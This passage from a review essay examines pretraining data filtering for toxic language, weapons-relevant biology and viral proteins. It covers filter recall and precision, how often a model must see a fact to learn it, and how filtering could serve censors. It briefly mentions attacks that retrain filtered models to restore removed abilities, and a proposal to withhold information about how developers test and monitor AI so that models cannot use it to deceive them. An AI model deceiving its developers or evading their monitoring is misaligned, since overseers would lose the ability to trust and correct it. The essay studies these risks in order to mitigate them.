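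Reflection leaves hate and abuse mostly to post-training. It trained a separate version of Beam on requests from every harm area in its policy, including harmless requests that look dangerous. It then merged what that version learned into the final model. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection doesn't explain why it postponed more specific filters.

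Some hostile text may also pass Beam's quality filters. When Reflection tested its quality classifier, it included well-written pages on taboo subjects as difficult cases, presumably so that the classifier wouldn't reject a page for its subject alone. Such a classifier would keep a good article about racism, but also some well-written racist text.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI names no filter for hate or abuse, and in post-training it taught the models to refuse many kinds of request. None of these developers gives Longpre and colleagues' reason for keeping toxic text, that a model needs it to recognise abuse. The developers may believe this, or they may find post-training easier to adjust.

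### What outsiders can't check

In August 2025, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on Deep Ignorance, complained that AI companies "don't really tell you anything" about pretraining (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She attributed this secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

Developers still disclose little about their filtering. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computation the filtering took, which makes results hard to compare. Google now gives less detail than in 2024, when it named rules and classifiers as its methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has one sentence on filtering for unsafe output and a short passage on personal data.

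None of the companies gives the share of text that its safety filters removed. Reflection does give such figures for its quality filters. Hand-written rules removed 63% of the deduplicated web tokens outside the non-English collection, and classifiers removed half of the rest.

Developers also don't report their filtering thresholds, except for the 0.939 in Anthropic's experiment. That number is of little use outside Anthropic, because a score has no meaning without the classifier that produced it.

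Error rates would be more informative. Reflection AI reports a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5% for its detector of blank pages in scanned documents, but no such figures for its sexual content filter. Chen and colleagues read some of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. They don't say how many they read, and reading only flagged documents can't show what the classifier missed. Without error rates, outsiders also can't tell whether these filters remove as much harmless writing about minorities as C4's word list did.

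Tests of how filtering affects models are just as rare. Only Anthropic compared models that were identical except for the filter. Wallace and colleagues compared two different products, and Google and Reflection tested only models trained on data that had already been filtered.

Even a full list of the removed documents would not show what a model had failed to learn. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers haven't yet established which training content produces which abilities, or how to reliably identify what to filter at scale. Anthropic's failed combination of classifiers shows how misleading an indirect measure can be. Outsiders would therefore learn more from a comparison of two smaller models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, than from any description of the filter, and a company could publish the scores without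 revealing what is in its corpus.

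## What the cases share and where they differ

Developers filter toxic language and weapons-relevant biology with similar tools, but with very different results. On one test, models trained with the heavier biology filters did no better than guessing, while models trained on strictly filtered web text still wrote something toxic after many prompts. Some of this difference comes from how reliably a filter finds each kind of text and how much of it stays in the corpus. The rest comes from what a model can learn from the remaining documents, including the harmless ones.

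### Agreement on what counts as harmful

Toxic language is hard to find partly because people disagree about what it is. The two students who reviewed web sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of their decisions, but they would have agreed on about 80% by chance if each had kept a random 89% of the sentences (0.89² + 0.11²). Those sentences were harder than average, but filters also make many mistakes on ordinary pages. GPT-4o missed 39% of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and more than a quarter of the pages it flagged for this were false alarms.

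The biology blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues built caught 98% of the biothreat proxy papers in their tests. But when Llama checked web pages that the list had flagged, it classed only about one in eight as proxy knowledge, so the blocklist is much less precise on web pages than GPT-4o is at identifying hateful pages.

Biology is easier to filter than toxic language because a word list can achieve high recall. A technical paper on modifying viruses has to use technical terms, so a list of those terms will catch almost any such paper, along with many harmless papers that use the same terms. Toxic language has no vocabulary that a writer must use, so a list of insults will miss polite contempt no matter how long the list is.

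The 98% also comes from labelled papers that include few borderline cases. Two biologists sorting borderline papers on vaccines or virus transmission might disagree about as often as the students did, because they would have to judge what somebody could do with the information, which is harder than judging what a paper is about.

### Residue and collateral loss in 410 million documents

Suppose a corpus has N documents and a share p of them is unwanted. A filter with recall r catches Npr of these and leaves a residue of

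Np(1 − r).

If the filter's precision is q, the documents it correctly catches are a share q of everything it removes. It therefore removes Npr/q documents in total, and the collateral loss is

Npr(1 − q)/q.

The table applies this to a corpus of 410 million documents, the size of the web corpus in Deep Ignorance. The first three rows are assumptions. The biology figures use the blocklist's recall and precision on the larger of its two test sets, with a prevalence of 0.5%. The toxicity figures are round numbers close to what Mendu and colleagues found for Common Crawl and for GPT-4o.

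| | Biology, high recall | Biology, lower recall | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (assumed) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Recall (assumed) | 98% | 80% | 70% |
| Precision (assumed) | 44% | 44% | 70% |
| Unwanted documents at the start | 2.05 million | 2.05 million | 16.4 million |
| Residue | 41,000 | 410,000 | 4.9 million |
| Collateral loss | 2.6 million | 2.1 million | 4.9 million |
| Unwanted share of what remains | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.25% |

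The toxicity filter leaves 120 times as many unwanted documents as the high-recall biology filter. This is because toxic text is 8 times as common as the biology text being filtered, and the toxicity filter misses 15 times as large a share of its targets (30% versus 2%).

Recall is also the least certain number in the table, since nobody has checked how much proxy knowledge the blocklist missed in the real corpus. If the blocklist's recall were 80% instead of 98%, the residue would be ten times as large. The collateral loss would hardly change, so a developer couldn't detect the problem from the amount of text the filter removed.

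The 44% precision estimate is probably too high for web pages. Llama's labels imply a precision of 13%, at which the high-recall filter would remove about 13.4 million harmless documents, or 3.3% of the corpus. The toxicity filter would remove fewer harmless documents, even though toxic text is eight times as common in this example.

These are counts of documents, a crude measure of what remains after filtering. A recipe page with one abusive comment counts as one toxic document, and so does a thread with hundreds of insults. One review article that the filter misses may contain more relevant facts than a hundred missed news stories.

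### How often a model must see a fact

Whether 41,000 missed documents matter depends on how often they repeat the same facts, because language models usually don't learn a fact that appears only once or twice in their training data. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how much repetition is needed. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and mixed short biographies of them into educational web text to make a billion-token corpus. Some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. A model with 42.5 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

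A difference in filter recall could easily cover that whole range. Suppose 500 documents in a corpus state a fact. A filter with 98% recall leaves about 10 of them, and one with 80% recall leaves about 100. If the same numbers applied to a larger model and corpus, the model would probably learn the fact from 100 documents and probably not from 10.

Exposure counts don't carry over directly between training runs, because a fact's share of the training text seems to matter more than the number of times it appears. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens in which each invented biography appeared about 3,000 times, and the model remembered almost none of them. That is about six exposures per billion tokens, a frequency at which the model that Lu and Zhang trained also failed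 to learn most facts. The two experiments agree well when compared by share, but not at all by count.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by limited capacity. Training lowers a model's average loss, and a small model can lower it more by using its parameters for common patterns in web text than by storing facts that hardly ever come up. A larger model has room for rarer facts. By their reasoning, the frequency f that a fact needs falls with the model's capacity M:

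f ∝ 1/M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments, the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Larger models also knew rarer facts in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though the slope differed between families. For these models, Wikipedia page views were used to estimate how common each fact was.

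Under this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model, about the size used in Deep Ignorance, would need a frequency about 200 times lower than the 70-million-parameter model. The 3,000 exposures that were too few for the small model would correspond to about 15 for the larger one in a corpus of the same size. On this very rough estimate, a fact stated in 10 remaining documents would still be too rare, but one stated in 100 might not be.

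Real facts probably need more repetition than that. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Under the rule, a model this large should need very few exposures. One reason for the gap is that many of the documents didn't state the fact. Only 33% of the documents in a sample the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. Web pages also express a fact in many ways, whereas the invented biographies used a few fixed sentences.

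People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the models' poor results on these rare questions weren't simply due to the questions being harder.

The kind of document that a filter misses may matter as much as the number. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. (Later estimates of the maximum range from 2 to 4 bits, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).) When useless filler made up seven-eighths of the text, storage of facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before each useful passage reduced that loss to a factor of two, because the token helped the model distinguish useful text from filler.

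A web address or a journal's standard layout might work similarly. If so, a model could learn more from 100 papers that a filter missed in one journal than from 100 forum posts scattered across the web. Concentrated content would then be easier to filter, but a model would also learn from it more easily if the filter failed.

The timing of a model's encounters with a fact also affects whether the model learns it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) suggests that a model never learns a fact if the gaps between encounters are too long, however long training lasts. In *LMEnt* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model learned the highest percentage of facts in the last stretch of training. That result is a reason to filter the annealing mixture carefully, even though annealing added almost no measurable proxy knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*.

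Earlier exposure may also make later learning easier. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that finished models given further training on new information learned hardly anything about rarely mentioned people and places. This could partly explain why the filtered models in Deep Ignorance were slow to relearn biology, since their earlier training data had contained so few of its names and concepts.

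Average loss doesn't reliably show whether a model has learned rare facts, so developers have to test for those facts directly. Lu and Zhang found that a model trained with less precise 4-bit arithmetic needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to learn facts mixed into web text, although its loss was only about 2% higher. A filter that keeps one model from learning a fact might therefore not do the same for another model with nearly the same loss.

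### Viral proteins, where labels are nearly exact

In language experiments, it is unclear whether a filtered model's remaining ability comes from documents the filter missed or from permitted text. The October 2026 protein study by Maiwald and colleagues largely avoids this problem, because species labels let them remove almost every viral protein and then test what a model could still do with viral proteins.

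The protein dataset started with about 50 million sequences. Removing all viral ones took out 434,907, or 0.88%. A broader filter also removed about 1.9 million nonviral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The labels still had some errors. For their list of the most dangerous viruses, the researchers had to manually add nine entries that automatic matching had missed, remove one false match, and add three viruses that cause disease in people but had no human host on record. Compared with filtering a web corpus, though, recall was very high and the narrower filters removed almost nothing by mistake.

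Removing the data did not fully remove the ability, since the filtered models still improved on viral tasks as they got larger. They must have learned something useful from the proteins of other organisms.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, and its predictions for viral proteins improved too. Their average correlation with the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a second collection of viral tests, the training closed 33% of the gap. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained clearly behind.

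However, when the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. Retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's total loss in predicting viral proteins. A filter can take away only what a model would otherwise have learned, so a small drop in performance may mean that the filter failed or that the unfiltered model was never good at the task.

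The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open used this approach in released models. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's abilities by training it on viral genomes that its developers had excluded. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so we can't tell how much of the loss this training repaired. Their pairs of filtered and unfiltered models allow that comparison.

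They found that further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of under $80 even for the largest model. They estimate that one of the training runs O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own filtered language models cost about $50. Computing is therefore a weak barrier in both cases, and access to the right data matters more. Most viral protein sequences are public, but O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous text would be much harder to collect than the labelled papers they used. They did not test this.

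### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Maini et al. and Li, Chen et al. both suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. This would explain why filtering alone did little to make models refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't fit the success of biology filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the suggestion holds only for propensities, such as being toxic, trying to comply with harmful requests or following a particular set of principles. A model can show these without any precise information. They argue that scientific and engineering knowledge is different because it is precise and comes from only a small subset of training documents. Filtering could therefore remove such knowledge reliably but have little effect on propensities. They present this as speculation and call for further research.

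The proposal combines two explanations. The first is that a filter can remove nearly all the relevant material if only a few documents contain it. The second is that some harmful content depends on precise facts, and a model that can make up a new insult from ordinary words still can't make up the correct result of a laboratory experiment.

Either difference could explain the results so far. The toxicity filter in the table leaves 120 times as many documents as the biology filter, and a model might learn to be rude from those alone. Or the number of remaining documents might hardly matter, because harmless novels and news reports already contain everything a model needs to learn to write an insult. The experiments on toxic language and biothreat proxy knowledge can't separate these explanations, because toxic language is both diffuse and imprecise, while proxy knowledge is both concentrated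 and precise. The other two cases in the table are the informative ones.

| | Concentrated in few documents | Spread across many documents |
|---|---|---|
| Precise knowledge | Biothreat proxy knowledge | Widely repeated facts |
| General tendency | A rare abusive style | Toxic language |

### Removing widely repeated facts

Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment on widely repeated facts, though they were not studying safety. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. Then they chose 100 trivia questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any chosen question, and trained a second model on the rest.

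The second model did much worse than the first on questions whose answers had been common. The two differed little on questions with rare answers, because the first model couldn't answer those either. Filtering can therefore remove a precise fact even if it is widespread on the web, which suggests that precision itself affects what filtering can remove.

Deleting the documents removed about 30% of C4. A more careful filter could have kept many of them, since a page can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. But it would still have had to delete a great many pages to remove a modest number of facts from the model. How widely the content is spread seems to affect mainly how much data a developer must discard, rather than whether removal works.

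The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of this. The researchers knew in advance which facts to remove, but a safety team often won't. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The shorter training could explain part of the drop, but probably not why the drop was so much larger for common facts.

### Removing a rare style

The evidence on rare styles is weaker. The 4chan experiment is the closest case, because posts from one forum board are a concentrated source of abuse. The model trained on C4 without these posts still scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, compared with 50 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Leaving out the posts did not remove the tendency to produce toxic text. But C4 contains toxic text from other sources, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on no toxic text would still produce it.

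Li and colleagues also measured general toxicity, not whether a model could write like someone from that board. A model that had never seen the board's slang might still be rude in ordinary English, but would probably get the slang wrong. Similarly, the hateful meaning of a coded slur is precise and fairly rare information, and a model can't work it out if the word looks harmless and every document that uses it is missing. A filter might therefore remove the precise knowledge in toxic language even if it doesn't make the model more polite.

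Removing facts about viruses from the training data doesn't make a model more likely to refuse questions about them. The medical model that gave bullying as the cause of botulism had lost the facts but still answered. A biology filter may make a model less able to help with a biological weapon without making it more likely to refuse.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests two other uses of filtering that could make a good test. One is to remove stories about misbehaving AI systems, so that models are less likely to imitate them. The other is to remove information about how developers test and monitor AI systems, so that models have less knowledge they could use to deceive developers. Both uses remove text about AI systems, but the first targets a tendency and the second targets knowledge. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, removing the information about testing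 and monitoring should work better, at least if developers can find both kinds of text equally well.

### What a model can build from permitted text

Put more simply, the cases may differ in whether a model could build the unwanted ability from text that the filter leaves in. Insults are easy to build this way, but isolated facts, such as a person's date of birth or the result of an experiment, are nearly impossible to reconstruct. Viral proteins fall in between because they share some patterns with other proteins.

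This would also cover skills, which are neither facts nor propensities. Gu and colleagues tested whether small models could learn to calculate the slope of a line through two points. They used so many combinations of points that memorising the answers would hardly help. As with the biographies, the models learned almost nothing until the examples passed a certain share of the corpus, then improved suddenly. So a filter could probably keep a small model from learning a skill by making examples of it scarce enough.

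A larger model might still be able to calculate a slope despite the filtering, because the calculation takes two subtractions and a division, which a capable model will have learned from other text. If so, filtering a skill should become less effective as models get better at reasoning, while filtering isolated facts should be less affected. The filtered protein and language models haven't shown this so far, as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept growing with size. But these models were all small compared with current commercial ones, and the experiments mostly measured prediction, not reasoning.

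In biology, weapons-relevant knowledge includes both isolated facts and ordinary laboratory practice, which a developer would want to keep. The multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Bio mostly test factual knowledge, so they may make filtering look more complete than it would be for a task that required planning and combining steps.

### Differences in how researchers test

Part of the contrast between toxicity and biology may come from the tests. Toxicity tests usually sample 25 continuations per prompt, so a model that writes something toxic in only 3% of continuations would do so at least once for 53% of prompts (1 − 0.97²⁵). Biology tests usually give the model one attempt at each question. A filter could therefore remove most of a model's tendency to write toxic text and still seem to fail, or leave some biology knowledge behind and seem to succeed.

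The tests also start from different levels of ability. The filtered biology models were small and knew relatively little to begin with. The models in the toxicity experiments were even smaller, but writing insults doesn't require a large model.

A fair comparison would use one corpus and remove both kinds of text with filters of similar recall. The evidence behind the proposal comes from separate experiments with different corpora and filters. Longpre and colleagues measured both toxic output and factual question answering on the same filtered versions of C4, but none of the filters they used on C4 targeted particular knowledge, so the accidental losses they measured don't establish how easily a filter could remove knowledge deliberately.

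Invented text could make such an experiment fairly cheap. Researchers could add made-up facts and a made-up style of insult to two versions of a corpus, concentrating each in a few recognisable documents in one version and scattering it across many in the other. They could then delete the same share of the added passages from both versions, train a model on each, and test which facts it learned and whether it picked up the style. Because the added text would be labelled, they would know the recall. Invented text would be less varied than real abuse or real science, and a small model might not behave like a large one, but the results would at least separate the effect of spread from that of precision.

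### Filtering as a tool for censors

A method that can remove precise facts from a model can also remove facts that a government or company wants to hide. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, raise this objection to alignment methods in general, including pretraining filters. They argue that researchers have paid attention to the accidental harms of these methods, such as marginalising groups that are poorly represented in alignment data, but much less to deliberate misuse.

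According to Ball and Hackemann, keyword filters can remove specific facts and historical events fairly easily, while classifiers can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. Better language models are making these classifiers easier to build. Ball and Hackemann consider filtering the most demanding of the methods they compare, because it requires control of the training process and a lot of computation. Its effects are also the deepest, since a model can't reproduce information it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

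They offer some evidence that this already happens. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of sensitive keywords as a first step in controlling their models' output. They also cite studies in which Western models withheld information when people asked in simplified Chinese. The developers of those models may not have intended this. Chinese authorities already control much of what people can publish in that language, so a model trained on the published text has the same gaps.

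The experiments on fact frequency suggest that censors could remove some subjects more easily than others. A local protest that only a few hundred pages describe would be easy to remove. A famous event appears in so many documents that removing it would also remove a lot of other text, as happened in the trivia experiment. But a censor may not mind losing that text, and a government that controls publishing can keep much of it off the web.

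Viewpoints may be harder to remove than Ball and Hackemann imply. If a viewpoint is more like a propensity than a fact, a model could reconstruct arguments for it from general knowledge, much as it can construct an insult. This is untested, and losing the facts behind an argument would still weaken it. A model trained mostly on official views might also present them as the normal ones, even if it could produce others when asked.

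Ball and Hackemann consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and don't want to stop it. They recommend competition between models, better audits, public education, and more thought from researchers about how others could use their methods. Audits would be difficult now because developers publish little about what they filter. Outsiders could still ask a model about well-documented events and compare its answers with those of competing models, but a gap in one model's knowledge wouldn't show whether the gap was deliberate.

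Users can also give the model the missing information. A censored model could probably use a banned newspaper article in its prompt, much as the filtered models in Deep Ignorance used abstracts. A censor who relied on filtering would therefore also have to control what people and models can find online.
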